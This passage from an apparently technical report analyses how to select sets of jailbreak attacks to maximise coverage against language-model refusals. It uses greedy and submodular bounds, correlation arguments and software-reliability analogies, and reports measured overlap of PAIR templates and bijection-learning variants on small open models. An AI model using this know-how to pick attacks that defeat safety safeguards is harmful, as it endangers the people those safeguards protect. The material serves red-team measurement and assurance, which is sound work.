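The theorem for greedy selection compares the greedy set only with other sets from the same pool. An attack outside the pool, perhaps one not yet invented, could succeed on every request without contradicting the theorem. The theorem also assumes that the gain from adding each attack is known exactly, so the guarantee is weaker for a team that estimates the gains from a few tests.

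The guarantee looks much weaker when stated in terms of failures. If OPT is 0.99 and k is large, the theorem guarantees only 0.626. On 1,000 requests, the best set would leave 10 unbroken, while the greedy set could leave as many as 374. The two sets might therefore lead to very different conclusions about which requests the target can withstand.

No efficient method can guarantee that the number of requests it leaves unbroken is within a fixed multiple of the best set's number. If the multiple were 100 and the best set left none unbroken, the method would also have to leave none, since 100 times zero is zero. Feige's result rules this out unless P = NP, because no efficient method can even distinguish a table where the best set breaks every request from one where it breaks about 63%. A team that cares about the last few percent has to rely on the limits it can calculate from its own table,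 or on an exact search.

### Attacks with different costs

So far every attack has counted as one unit of the budget, but one attack may need a single query per request and another several hundred. If the budget is a total number of queries, greedy selection can do arbitrarily badly. Suppose the budget is 100 queries per request. One attack uses all 100 and breaks 20% of the requests, while ten others use 10 each and break a different 10% each. Greedy selection takes the 100-query attack and stops at 20%, although the ten 10-query attacks together would have broken every request.

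Greedy selection can also fail when it chooses the attack with the largest gain per query. Suppose the team has 100 queries. One attack uses 1 query and breaks 2% of the requests, and another uses 100 queries and breaks all of them. Greedy selection takes the first because it breaks more requests per query, which leaves 99 queries, too few to run the second.

The simple solution is to run the gain-per-query method, find the best single attack that fits the budget, and keep whichever does better. This guarantees at least (1 − 1/e)/2, or about 32%, of the optimum. A more thorough method starts from every set of up to three attacks that fits the budget and extends each by gain per query. This raises the guarantee to 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, but the number of calculations grows with the fifth power of the pool size, which makes the method impractical for 1,500 attacks.

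Greedy selection can do much worse when it ignores how much of the budget each item uses. One of Smola's experiments selected from the 57 subjects of MMLU, a knowledge test with between 100 and 1,534 questions per subject. The budget was 1% of all the questions. Subjects chosen by gain per question predicted 84% of the variation in the other scores, compared with 71% for random subjects and only 37% for a greedy choice that ignored length.

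A team may also want to limit how many attacks of each kind it uses, for example at most two that rely on translation and two that rely on role-play. Greedy selection still works if it skips attacks that would exceed a limit, but its guarantee falls to half the success probability of the best set that obeys the limits.

### Which attack to run first

Greedy selection also produces an order. The first five attacks it picks are the greedy set for k = 5 and the first ten are the greedy set for k = 10, so a team can start running attacks before it knows how many it will have time for. The best sets don't have this property. In the 12-request table, the best single attack is A, but the best pair is C and D.

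A team that stops working on a request once an attack breaks it may care more about how soon the first success comes than about coverage after exactly k attacks. In the greedy order A, C, D, 8 requests break on the first attempt, 2 on the second and 2 on the third, an average of 1.5 attempts. In the order C, D, 6 requests break on the first attempt and 6 on the second, which also averages 1.5. Greedy selection covers fewer requests than C and D when the budget is two attacks, but it ties with them on this measure because the two extra requests it breaks on the first attempt offset the two it breaks on the third.

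Feige, Lovász and Tetali (2002), in *Approximating Min-sum Set Cover*, proved that the average number of attempts needed to break a request under the greedy order is at most four times the lowest possible average, counting only requests that some attack in the pool can break. Suppose R requests are still unbroken and the next greedy attack breaks X of them. No attack in the pool can break more than X of those R, so in any order, at least half of them are still unbroken after R/(2X) attempts. The proof loses one factor of 2 by counting only half of the requests and another by counting only half of the R/X attempts. They also showed that guaranteeing any fixed factor below 4 is NP-hard.

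A team might instead want to reach a coverage target with as few attacks as possible. *Submodularity In Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes this as the dual of the fixed-k problem. The greedy method is the same, except that it stops when F reaches the target. In the example, it needs three attacks to break all 12 requests, although two would be enough. In general, the greedy list for breaking all of n requests can be longer than the shortest one by a factor of about ln n (the natural logarithm), which is nearly 6 for 360 requests. Feige's 1998 paper showed that efficient methods can't guarantee a substantially better factor here either, under an assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP.

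## When does choosing different attacks beat choosing the strongest ones?

If the attacks in the pool succeed independently of each other, it never does. Hunter and colleagues proved this in their work on start-ups. Write p(a) for the ASR of attack a. Independent attacks all fail with a probability equal to the product of their failure rates, so

F(S) = 1 − product over a in S of (1 − p(a))

Replacing any attack in the set with a stronger one shrinks one factor of the product and raises F, so the best set is the k attacks with the highest ASRs. Greedy selection finds this set because it always adds the strongest remaining attack. The gain from adding an attack is its ASR times the chance that all the attacks already chosen fail, and that chance is the same for every candidate.

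Suppose three independent attacks have ASRs of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, and the team can choose two (k = 2). The two strongest cover 70% of requests. If the team replaces the 0.4 attack with the 0.3 attack because the weaker one seems more original, coverage falls to 65%.

Two attacks are independent here if, in the success table, the share of requests that both break equals the product of their ASRs. A larger set is independent if the same holds for every combination of its attacks. Diversity can improve coverage only by changing which requests the attacks break together.

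When attacks succeed or fail independently, choosing the k strongest also maximises the expected number of successes and the chance of at least two or at least three successes. Hunter and colleagues add that this choice maximises the expected logarithm of the return, a standard investment goal, if every success pays the same large amount and every failure the same small one. So the conflict Chen and Karger describe in search, between returning many relevant results and returning at least one, can arise only when outcomes are dependent.

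### A formula for two attacks

The outcome correlation ρ is 1 if two attacks break exactly the same requests and 0 if they are independent. It is negative if each tends to succeed where the other fails. For attacks with ASRs p and q,

ρ = (share of requests both break − pq) / √(p(1 − p) q(1 − q))

Union coverage is p + q minus the share that both break. Solving the definition of ρ for that share and substituting gives

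F = p + q − pq − ρ √(p(1 − p) q(1 − q))

Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, uses the same formula for the chance that at least one stage of an automated security system makes an error. If both attacks have the same ASR p, the square root is just p(1 − p), and the formula simplifies to

F = p + p(1 − p)(1 − ρ)

The first attack contributes p. An independent second attack adds p(1 − p), and a positive correlation ρ removes a fraction ρ of that gain. With p = 0.5, the second attack adds 25 percentage points if ρ = 0, 5 points if ρ = 0.8, nothing if ρ = 1, and 50 points if ρ = −1.

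When the ASRs differ, the team may have to trade strength against correlation. Suppose it has already chosen an attack with an ASR of 0.50 and has two candidates for the second place:

| Candidate | ASR | ρ with the first attack | Gain if independent | Lost to correlation | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong but similar | 0.45 | 0.8 | 0.225 | 0.199 | 0.026 |
| Weak but independent | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.125 |

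The weaker attack adds nearly five times as much as the stronger one. The stronger attack would be better only if its correlation with the first were below about 0.40. At ρ = 0.8, it adds no more than an independent attack with an ASR of about 5%.

### The 12-request table again

In the table from the first section, A and B overlap heavily, A and C are exactly independent, and C and D are perfect complements.

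| Pair | ρ | F if independent | Actual F |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.84 | 0.861 | 0.667 |
| A, C | 0 | 0.833 | 0.833 |
| A, D | 0 | 0.833 | 0.833 |
| B, C | 0.17 | 0.792 | 0.750 |
| B, D | −0.17 | 0.792 | 0.833 |
| C, D | −1 | 0.750 | 1.000 |

A team that knew only the ASRs and assumed independence would rank the worst pair, A and B, first and the best pair, C and D, last.

B adds nothing to A, even though their correlation is 0.84, not 1. Two attacks with different ASRs can't break exactly the same requests, so their correlation can't reach 1, and the maximum is far lower if one is much weaker than the other. For example, if one attack breaks half the requests and another breaks 5%, all of which the first also breaks, the second is useless alongside the first, but their correlation is only 0.23. Two attacks that each break 5% of requests and never the same one have a correlation of −0.05,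 which is close to the 0 of independent attacks.

This makes a fixed limit on correlation a poor way to pick attacks. A rule that rejects anything correlated above 0.5 with an earlier choice would keep the useless 5% attack. Hunter and colleagues used a limit of this kind for their fantasy sports entries, building each line-up to have the highest expected score they could find, subject to a minimum variance and a maximum covariance with each earlier line-up. Their line-ups finished in the top ten several times in contests with thousands of entries, although it's unclear from those results how much the covariance limit contributed. They had no table of past results for each possible line-up. A red team that has such a table for its attacks can calculate marginal gains directly, and these already account for both strength and overlap.

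### A weaker start-up chosen first

One of the start-up portfolios shows the trade-off. The model gave the first choice, a mobile gaming company called Funzio, a 54% chance of going public or being acquired. Greedy selection then chose Longboard Media, at 43%, over AirTouch Communications, at 49%.

If all three companies had been independent, AirTouch would have added 22.5 percentage points and Longboard 19.8. But in the model, companies founded in the same year share uncertain parameters, so their outcomes are positively correlated. A correlation of only about 0.1 between AirTouch and Funzio would be enough to make AirTouch add less than Longboard. Longboard raised the portfolio's chance of at least one success from 54% to 74%, about what an independent company would have added.

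Other companies then bought both Funzio and Longboard, while AirTouch had not got beyond an early funding round when the researchers collected their data in 2016. One case is weak evidence about the method, but it shows that a small correlation can change the choice between two candidates with similar success rates.

### The range of possible coverage

If a team knows only the ASRs, it can still put limits on F:

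largest ASR in S ≤ F(S) ≤ the smaller of 1 and the sum of the ASRs

Coverage is at the lower limit when the strongest attack breaks every request that any of the others breaks. It is at the upper limit when no two attacks break the same request, or when the attacks together break everything. For ten attacks with equal ASRs, the possibilities are:

| ASR of each attack | F if identical | F if independent | Highest possible F |
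|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 10% |
| 5% | 5% | 40.1% | 50% |
| 10% | 10% | 65.1% | 100% |
| 20% | 20% | 89.3% | 100% |
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | 100% |

Compared with independent attacks, duplicates can lower coverage far more than complementary attacks can raise it. For ten attacks with ASRs of 1%, making them identical divides coverage by 9.6, while making them perfectly complementary multiplies it by only 1.05. The gain is small because independent attacks this weak rarely succeed on the same request, which leaves little overlap to remove. As the ASRs get smaller, the loss from duplication approaches a factor of k, the number of attacks.

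The possible improvement has a much lower limit. Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2009), in *Correlation Robust Stochastic Optimization*, studied planning problems in which the planner knows how likely each event is but not how the events are related. They defined the correlation gap as the expected cost under the worst possible dependence divided by the expected cost under independence, with the individual probabilities held fixed. Their worst case is the one with the highest value, which for a red team counting successes is the best case. They proved that the gap is at most e/(e − 1), or about 1.58, for any cost that is monotone and submodular. (*Correlation gap* is their name, but *Combinatorial Prophet Inequalities* (2016) credits the inequality itself to a 2007 paper by Calinescu and co-authors.)

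For union coverage the proof takes only a few lines. Let s be the sum of the ASRs.

1. For any p, 1 − p is at most e^(−p). Multiplying these together, independent attacks all fail with probability at most e^(−s), so their coverage is at least 1 − e^(−s).
2. With any kind of dependence, coverage is at most s, and never more than 1.
3. The gap is therefore at most (the smaller of s and 1) / (1 − e^(−s)). This ratio rises until s = 1 and falls after that, so its highest value is 1/(1 − 1/e), or 1.58.

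For a fixed number of attacks, the limit is a little lower. *On the Correlation Gap of Matroids* (Husić, Koh and colleagues, 2022) works out the case where each of k attacks has an ASR of 1/k. Independent attacks cover 1 − (1 − 1/k)^k of the requests, while perfectly complementary ones cover them all. Complementary attacks therefore cover 4/3 times as many requests as independent ones when there are two attacks, and 1.54 times as many when there are ten. C and D reach the two-attack limit because together they cover every request, while independent attacks with the same ASRs would cover 0.75 of them.

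These ratios are the reciprocals of the greedy guarantees from the previous section, and the worst cases match too. Three independent attacks that each break a third of 27 requests would break 19 on average, the same number that greedy selection breaks in the 27-request example.

Agrawal and colleagues suggest using the gap to judge whether learning the correlations is worthwhile. For a red team, overestimating coverage is the bigger risk. If it calculates coverage from ASRs alone and assumes independence, the true figure can be at most 1.58 times its estimate, but it can be lower by a factor of nearly k.

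### How much can a team lose by taking the strongest attacks?

In any pool, the k strongest attacks together cover at least 1/k of OPT, the most that any k attacks can cover. This is because they cover at least as much as the single strongest attack, and no set of k attacks can cover more than k times what that attack covers.

The k attacks with the highest attack success rates (ASRs) can cover little more than 1/k of the requests that the best set of k attacks would cover. Suppose a pool has ten copies of an attack that breaks 10% of requests, and ten other attacks that each break a different 9.9%. With k = 10, choosing the highest ASRs covers 10% of requests, while choosing the ten weaker attacks would cover 99%.

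If the k strongest attacks are independent of each other, the loss is much smaller, and they reach at least 63% of OPT regardless of the other attacks in the pool. No other set of k attacks has a higher sum of ASRs, so OPT can't exceed the highest coverage that attacks with these ASRs could have under any dependence. By the correlation gap, that maximum is at most 1.58 times the coverage of the k strongest.

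So the team can check how much its strongest attacks overlap to see how much it could gain by choosing different ones. If the strongest attacks are nearly copies of each other, replacing some with weaker attacks that break different requests could increase coverage several times. If they are independent, a perfectly complementary set would improve coverage by at most 58%.

### Estimating coverage from pairs

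Sometimes a team knows how often each pair of attacks succeeds together but doesn't have the full table. Hunter and colleagues faced this problem in fantasy sports, where calculating the chance that at least one of many line-ups wins is difficult. They approximated it using pairs:

F(S) ≈ (sum of the ASRs) − (sum, over all pairs, of the share of requests both attacks break)

For three independent events with probability 0.01 each, this gives 0.029700, while the true value is 0.029701. But if the three events are identical, it gives 0.03 − 0.03 = 0, while the true value is 0.01, because the first sum counts each joint success three times and the second subtracts it three times, once for each pair. With a fourth identical event, the approximation would be −0.02.

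Hunter and colleagues intended the approximation for rare wins that aren't strongly correlated. Many attacks in a red team's pool will succeed too often for it to be accurate, even if they are independent. Five independent attacks with ASRs of 0.5 cover 97% of requests, but the approximation gives zero. Correlation makes the approximation inaccurate for weak attacks too. Li shows that if every pair has the same positive correlation ρ and the ASRs are very small, the approximation reaches zero at about 1 + 2/ρ attacks, which is eight attacks if ρ = 0.3 and four if ρ = 0.8.

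The approximation is never too high, so it is a safe lower limit. For an upper limit, Li uses an older method that subtracts fewer overlaps. The team puts the attacks in some order and, for each one after the first, subtracts its overlap with only one earlier attack. This can't subtract too much, because an attack adds at most as many requests to the whole set of earlier attacks as it adds to that one attack. For three identical events, the upper limit is 0.03 − 0.02 = 0.01, which is exact.

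For all four attacks in the 12-request table, the ASRs add up to 27 requests and the six pairwise overlaps add up to 22. The approximation therefore gives 27 − 22 = 5 requests, although the four attacks together break all 12. The upper limit subtracts only the overlaps of B, C and D with A (7, 4 and 4 requests), which gives 27 − 15 = 12.

No formula based on pairs can always be exact, however. Li gives an example with three attacks, which works out as follows on 100 requests:

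| Table | Broken by none | By exactly one | By exactly two | By all three | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 27 | 0 | 69 | 4 | 0.73 |
| Second | 4 | 69 | 0 | 27 | 0.96 |

If these requests are split evenly among the attacks, then in both tables each attack breaks 50 requests, and both attacks in any pair break the same 27. Every pairwise correlation is therefore 0.08. Independent attacks with the same ASRs would cover 87.5%, so coverage in the second table is higher than under independence, even though every pair is positively correlated.

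### If no two attacks are correlated

If a team checks every pair of attacks in its set and finds no correlation, this rules out the worst duplication, though the attacks may still not be fully independent. Coverage is then at least 1/1.299, or 77%, of what full independence would give (Dughmi, Kalayci and Patel, 2023, *Limitations of Stochastic Selection with Pairwise Independent Priors*). For ten attacks with ASRs of 10%, that guarantees coverage of 50%, compared with 10% if the attacks could be copies of one another.

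Coverage can still be well above the independent level. Ramachandra and Natarajan (2020), in *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence*, found the exact upper limit when every pair is independent:

F ≤ (sum of the ASRs) − (largest ASR) × (sum of the other ASRs), or 1 if that is smaller

For the same ten attacks, this limit is 1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.91, while full independence gives 0.65. A set can therefore have high coverage even if no pair of attacks is negatively correlated. Ramachandra and Natarajan also proved that the highest coverage possible under any dependence is at most 4/3 of this limit, for any number of attacks and any ASRs.

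That 4/3 result is specific to the goal of at least one success. A team might instead give partial credit for a second success on the same request, which is also submodular. Researchers had conjectured that 4/3 would hold for every monotone submodular objective, but an AI-assisted counterexample with five items disproved this. Ramachandra (2026) then proved in *Dimension Dependent Correlation Gap Bounds under Restricted Independence* that 4/3 holds for up to four items, and that the worst case rises to e/(e − 1) as the number of items grows.

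## How does shared difficulty limit what more attacks can add?

Attacks that work in different ways can still be correlated, because they all face the same requests and safeguards. Suppose a target has a filter that blocks the same 40% of requests whichever attack is used, and each attack independently succeeds half the time on the other 60%. Each attack then has an ASR of 30%. A team that assumed the attacks were fully independent would expect ten of them to cover 97% of the requests. Ten would cover just under 60%, and adding more could never raise coverage above 60%.

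An eleventh attack of the same kind would add 0.03 percentage points. An attack that succeeded on a tenth of the filtered requests and no others would add 4 points, even though its ASR would be only 4%.

Requests can also differ in difficulty even when no single safeguard causes the difference. A model may refuse some harmful requests much more consistently than others, and most attacks will then do badly on the same ones.

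### Averaging over easy and hard requests

As in the first section, let p(a, r) be the probability that attack a succeeds on request r. If the outcomes of different attacks are independent once the request is fixed, then

P(every attack in S fails) = average over requests r of [ product over a in S of (1 − p(a, r)) ]

A team that assumes independence averages each attack's failure rate over the requests and then multiplies the averages, which is the wrong order.

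The effect is easiest to see when all the attacks have the same success profile, which means that on any given request r they all succeed with the same probability, θ(r). Let q be the average of θ over the requests, so that every attack has an ASR of q. The coverage of k attacks is then

F = 1 − average of (1 − θ)^k

Suppose θ is 0.9 on half of the requests and 0.1 on the other half, so q = 0.5. Two attacks both fail on 1% of the easy requests and 81% of the hard ones, which averages 41%. They cover 59% of requests, compared with 75% if they were independent. Ten attacks cover 83%, compared with 99.9% under independence, because all ten have a 35% chance of failing on each hard request.

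Jensen's inequality shows that the error always goes in this direction. For two or more attacks, the curve (1 − x)^k bends upwards, so a straight line joining two points on it lies above the curve. In the example with k = 2, the middle of the line is at 0.41 and the curve below it is at 0.25. Jensen's inequality extends this to an average over any number of points:

average of (1 − θ)^k ≥ (1 − q)^k, and so F ≤ 1 − (1 − q)^k

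The right-hand side is the coverage of k independent attacks, so assuming independence overstates the coverage of attacks with the same profile unless every request is equally difficult.

For two attacks, the overstatement equals the variance of θ, which is 0.16 in the example. The outcome correlation c between any two attacks is this variance divided by q(1 − q), or 0.64. The outcomes are correlated because a failure is evidence that the request is hard. After one attack fails, the request has a 90% chance of being hard, and the next attack's chance of success falls from 50% to 18%.

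### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Software engineers ran into this problem in the 1980s, when they hoped to make critical software safer with N-version programming. In this method, separate teams each write their own version of a program, all the versions run on the same input, and a majority vote decides the output. If the versions failed independently, a few fairly reliable programs would make an extremely reliable system. In red teaming, the programs correspond to attacks and the inputs to requests.

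Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other, and each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a trusted version.

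The programs were individually very good. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If failures were independent, the programs' individual failure rates would imply only about 126 such inputs. Three or more failed together on 704 inputs, compared with less than one expected under independence. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

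Drawing the students from different universities didn't help much. One version from Virginia and one from California failed together 325 times, compared with about two expected under independence. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, more than one student overlooked a case when checking whether three points lie on a straight line. This mistake made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

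A year earlier, Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had explained how programmers can work separately and still produce programs that fail together. They defined the intensity of coincident errors as the share of a population of programmers whose programs fail on a given input. Programs drawn at random from this population fail independently on any given input, but over a random input they fail independently only if this share is the same for practically every input.

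Failures can be rare and still far from independent. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, nearly 99% of inputs cause no failures, and no input makes more than 10% of programs fail. A majority-vote system needs 17 versions to get its failure probability below one in a billion, but would need only 5 if failures were independent. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, give a small example in which a random program fails 0.58% of the time. Two random programs fail together 0.37% of the time, about 110 times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

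A red team can apply this model by letting θ(r) be the share of a large pool of attacks that breaks request r. Jensen's inequality then applies to the average coverage of k attacks drawn at random from the pool, even if every cell in the success table is a fixed 0 or 1. A particular set can do much better than this average. Eckhardt and Lee note that two particular programs may fail on entirely different inputs, and greedy selection similarly favors attacks that break requests the others miss. But no selection helps with a request that no attack in the pool can break.

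*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents as the programmers. The 48 accepted versions came from five agent systems and covered three programming languages. Two or more versions failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with 115 expected if the versions failed independently. Most of the faulty versions went wrong on the same two of the program's 15 launch conditions, often by calculating the wrong circle around three points. Using different languages didn't remove the problem. Of the 146 pairs of versions in different languages where both versions failed at least once, 81 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs.

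Majority voting among three versions still helped, reducing the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But a single version that failed 10,469 times accounted for more than half of the original average, and the other two versions in a trio could usually outvote it. Voting helped much less when versions shared mistakes, and the worst trios still failed on 419 inputs.

### Attacks that find different requests hard

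So far, all the attacks have had the same difficulty profile. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs written by different methods, each with its own pattern of difficulty. Littlewood and colleagues explain the result using the example of a nuclear plant's safety system, which has two channels, either of which can shut the plant down on its own. The system fails only if both channels fail, just as a set of attacks fails on a request only if every attack fails.

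For two attacks with ASRs p and q, the extended model gives

P(both fail) = (1 − p)(1 − q) + covariance of the two failure rates over the requests

This is the previous section's two-attack formula written in terms of failures, so a negative covariance again raises coverage. The earlier attack succeeds on 90% of one half of the requests and 10% of the other. If it is paired with an attack that has the opposite strengths, then on every request one attack has a 10% chance of failing and the other a 90% chance, so both fail 9% of the time. Together they cover 91% of requests, compared with 75% for two independent attacks and 59% for two attacks like the earlier one.

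Littlewood and Miller showed in 1989 that different methods can do better than independence, but there is less evidence that this happens in practice. According to a 2001 review by Littlewood and colleagues, the 1989 paper calculated the correlation in difficulty from two sets of experimental data. The correlation was positive in Knight and Leveson's data and negative in an experiment with deliberately planted errors, which Littlewood and colleagues call rather contrived. They also see no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real software project. A red team is better placed because it can measure the covariance from its success table.

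Mixing methods can help even if the covariance is positive. Suppose that on some request an attack of type A fails with probability a and one of type B with probability b. Since (a − b)² can't be negative, ab is at most (a² + b²)/2. Averaging over requests, a mixed pair fails completely no more often than the average of an AA pair and a BB pair. So if two As and two Bs would cover the same share of requests, one of each covers at least as much. (If B is much weaker than A, two As may still be the better choice.)

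Littlewood and Miller also proved that, all else being equal, the best design for this kind of system uses every available method and spreads them as evenly as possible. With five places and three methods (A, B and C), AABBC is better than AAABC.

### Equal correlations and different ceilings

The average correlation between a team's attacks doesn't determine how much coverage they could ever reach. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* shows this with two models in which every attack has an ASR of 0.1 and every pair of attacks has a correlation of 0.1.

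In the first model, difficulty follows a Beta(0.9, 8.1) distribution, a smooth spread of success rates between 0 and 1 with an average of 0.1. About a tenth of the requests have success rates below 1%, but none is impossible. In the second model, 47.4% of requests are impossible and each attack succeeds on the rest with probability 0.19. The formulas give the following coverage, with independent attacks for comparison:

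| Number of attacks | Independent | Beta difficulty | Some requests impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 19.0% | 18.1% | 18.1% |
| 5 | 41.0% | 35.3% | 34.3% |
| 10 | 65.1% | 51.6% | 46.2% |
| 20 | 87.8% | 67.5% | 51.9% |
| 100 | 99.997% | 90.3% | 52.6% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 100% | 52.6% |

The two correlated models agree for one and two attacks, because the ASR and the pairwise correlation determine those figures exactly. The models differ from the third attack onwards, because the coverage of three attacks depends on the averages of θ, θ² and θ³, and the correlation does not determine the average of θ³.

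The two models also differ in how likely the next attack is to succeed on a request that has resisted all the earlier ones. After ten failures, the chance is 4.7% in the Beta model and 2.3% in the other. After 50 failures, it is still 1.5% in the Beta model but only about 1 in 180,000 in the other, because by then the request is almost certainly impossible to break. In the Beta model, the chance falls slowly enough that every request eventually breaks.

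The ASR and the correlation do give a lowest possible ceiling for attacks with the same profile. Let u be the share of requests that these attacks can break at all. The average of θ on those requests is q/u, so the average of θ² over all requests is at least u × (q/u)², or q²/u. The ASR and correlation fix that average at q² + cq(1 − q). Rearranging gives

u ≥ q / (q + c(1 − q))

With q = c = 0.1, the ceiling can be anywhere from 52.6% (the model with impossible requests) to 100% (the Beta model).

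The ceiling also applies only to attacks with this profile, because a request that is impossible for one kind of attack may be easy for another.

### Can testing establish a ceiling?

Suppose a team runs ten attacks on each of 360 requests in the second model. If each impossible request instead had a success rate of one in a million, the chance that any of the 3,600 results would be different is less than 0.2%, so the team could not tell which version of the model was right. But the ceiling would rise from 52.6% to 100%. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* proves more generally that, for any fixed number of tests, there is a success rate too small to distinguish from zero.

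More testing lowers the attack success rate that could go unnoticed, but never to zero. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that about 4,600 tests without a failure are needed for 99% confidence that a system fails at most once in 1,000 uses, and about 46,000 for once in 10,000. By the same calculation, a team would need about 4,600 independent, unsuccessful attempts at a request to be 99% confident that such attempts succeed at most 0.1% of the time. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming that redundant software versions fail independently at the extremely low failure rates life-critical systems require.

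A team can estimate the ceiling by fitting a curve to its results, but the estimate will depend heavily on the curve. For example, fitting a Beta distribution assumes that unlimited attempts would break every request. Maple and colleagues found that three versions of an attack together left 12% of requests unbroken on one model and 7% on another, but three versions are far too few to show whether any of those requests are impossible to break.

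A practical limit is much easier to establish. If each attempt at a request has a one-in-a-million chance of success, an attacker needs about 700,000 independent attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once. For a team or an attacker limited to 100 attempts, success is practically impossible. A tester can therefore report how much coverage rose over the attempts made, without claiming to know how high it would eventually rise with more.

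Judge errors make even this harder. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes a test that sent unchanged requests to a model many times. The apparent success rate was 100% when the judge only checked for refusal phrases, 50% when a language model evaluated the answers, and 42% in an informal manual review. The paper leaves open how many of the extra successes from repeated sampling are real, since some may be incoherent answers that the judge wrongly counts as successes.

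False successes also build up over repeated attempts, so even an impossible request will eventually look breakable.

### Effective sample size

Statisticians have a standard way to allow for correlation when they estimate an average. If n results have the same success rate and every pair has correlation c, their average is as precise as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

independent results. This number is the effective sample size. With c = 0.1, ten attacks on one request count as about 5.3 independent results. Even an unlimited number would count as only 10, because repeated attacks on one request reveal how hard that request is but not how hard the others are.

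This helps a team work out how accurately it has measured an ASR. If the team runs ten such attacks on each of 360 randomly chosen requests, its 3,600 results are about as informative as 1,895 independent ones. With an ASR of 10%, the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) is 0.69 percentage points, compared with 0.50 for 3,600 independent results. Adding requests would usually improve accuracy more than running more of the same attacks on the old ones.

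Putting the effective sample size into the formula for independent attacks gives the wrong coverage, even for two attacks. With q = c = 0.1, it gives 17.4% for two attacks instead of 18.1%. For ten attacks, it gives 1 − 0.9^5.26, or about 43%, which is lower than the true figure in both models above. For an unlimited number of attacks, it gives 65%, which is too high for the model with impossible requests and too low for the Beta model.

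The variance of each result and the correlations between pairs determine the precision of an average, but they don't determine coverage, which depends on how often all the attacks fail together. The effective sample size therefore doesn't measure coverage. It doesn't measure cost either, because the team still has to pay for all ten attacks.

A team that knows only q and c can give a range for coverage instead. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* derives a lower limit that holds for any dependence between the attacks:

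F ≥ nq / (1 + (n − 1)(q + c(1 − q)))

For ten attacks with q = c = 0.1, this is 37%. If the attacks also have the same success profile, Jensen's inequality gives an upper limit of 65%.

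## How much do real jailbreak attacks overlap?

Maple and colleagues, who introduced the term union coverage, measured it for two kinds of attack on small open models. They used 100 requests from HarmBench, a public set of 400 harmful requests, and kept the seven harm categories in the same proportions as the full set. The first attack was PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites the request after each refusal. PAIR has three templates, which steer the rewriting toward role-play, logical appeal or an appeal to authority.

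They ran each template on every request with one, two and three rounds of rewriting. In the table below, the "if independent" column is a calculation from the paper's rates, not a result in the paper. It multiplies the three failure rates and subtracts the product from 100%.

| Target | Rounds | Role-play | Logic | Authority | Union if independent | Actual union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 19% | 17% | 24% | 48.9% | 48% |
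| Mistral-7B | 2 | 42% | 31% | 47% | 78.8% | 75% |
| Mistral-7B | 3 | 53% | 55% | 69% | 93.4% | 88% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1 | 28% | 31% | 35% | 67.7% | 66% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 2 | 53% | 56% | 61% | 91.9% | 88% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 3 | 61% | 64% | 75% | 96.5% | 93% |

With one round, the templates are almost independent. On Mistral-7B, three copies of the best template would have covered 24% of requests. The three different templates together covered 48%, less than a point below the coverage expected if they were independent. Even with three rounds, their combined coverage is only 5.4 points below the coverage expected under independence.

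The gap looks larger when counted in failures. After three rounds on Mistral-7B, 12 requests were still unbroken, nearly double the 6.6 that independence predicts. On Qwen3-0.6B, 7 were unbroken, double the predicted 3.5. Chance alone probably doesn't explain this. If each template's successes fell on random requests, 12 or more would survive all three templates on Mistral-7B only about 1% of the time, and 7 or more on Qwen3-0.6B about 4% of the time.

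Shared difficulty can explain why the overlap shows up mainly in the later rounds. If 8% of the requests resist all three templates on Mistral-7B and the templates are independent on the rest, the predicted unions are 48.0%, 75.8% and 88.1%, close to the actual 48%, 75% and 88%. After one round, the attacks have failed on about half the requests, so the resistant ones have little effect on the total, but after three rounds they make up most of the remaining failures. For Qwen3-0.6B, a resistant share of 5% gives 66.5%, 88.8% and 92.7%, also close to the actual figures. Other patterns of difficulty could produce the same totals.

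Maple and colleagues ran a second attack on the same 100 requests. On Mistral-7B, its variants together broke all of them, including the 12 that had survived PAIR.

They also drew greedy curves, starting from the best configuration and then repeatedly adding the one that broke the most new requests. For PAIR, the pool had nine configurations (three templates at three depths), and coverage stopped at 88% on Mistral-7B and 93% on Qwen3-0.6B. The three-round configurations reached the same totals by themselves, so the six shorter ones added no coverage, probably because a three-round run includes the first two rounds.

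### Thirty-six variants of one attack

The second attack, bijection learning, asks for harmful content in a code. Maple and colleagues tried six levels of scrambling for the code and six numbers of examples before the request, and ran all 36 combinations on Mistral-7B, Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.1-8B.

On Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.1-8B, 24 of the 36 variants never succeeded. The best variant on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded on 17% of requests, and at least one of the 36 succeeded on 43%.

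Six of the variants left the text unscrambled and differed only in the number of examples. They included the best variant on each of the three targets, and they overlapped heavily:

| Target | Best of the six | Union if independent | Actual union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 81% | 99.9% | 95% |
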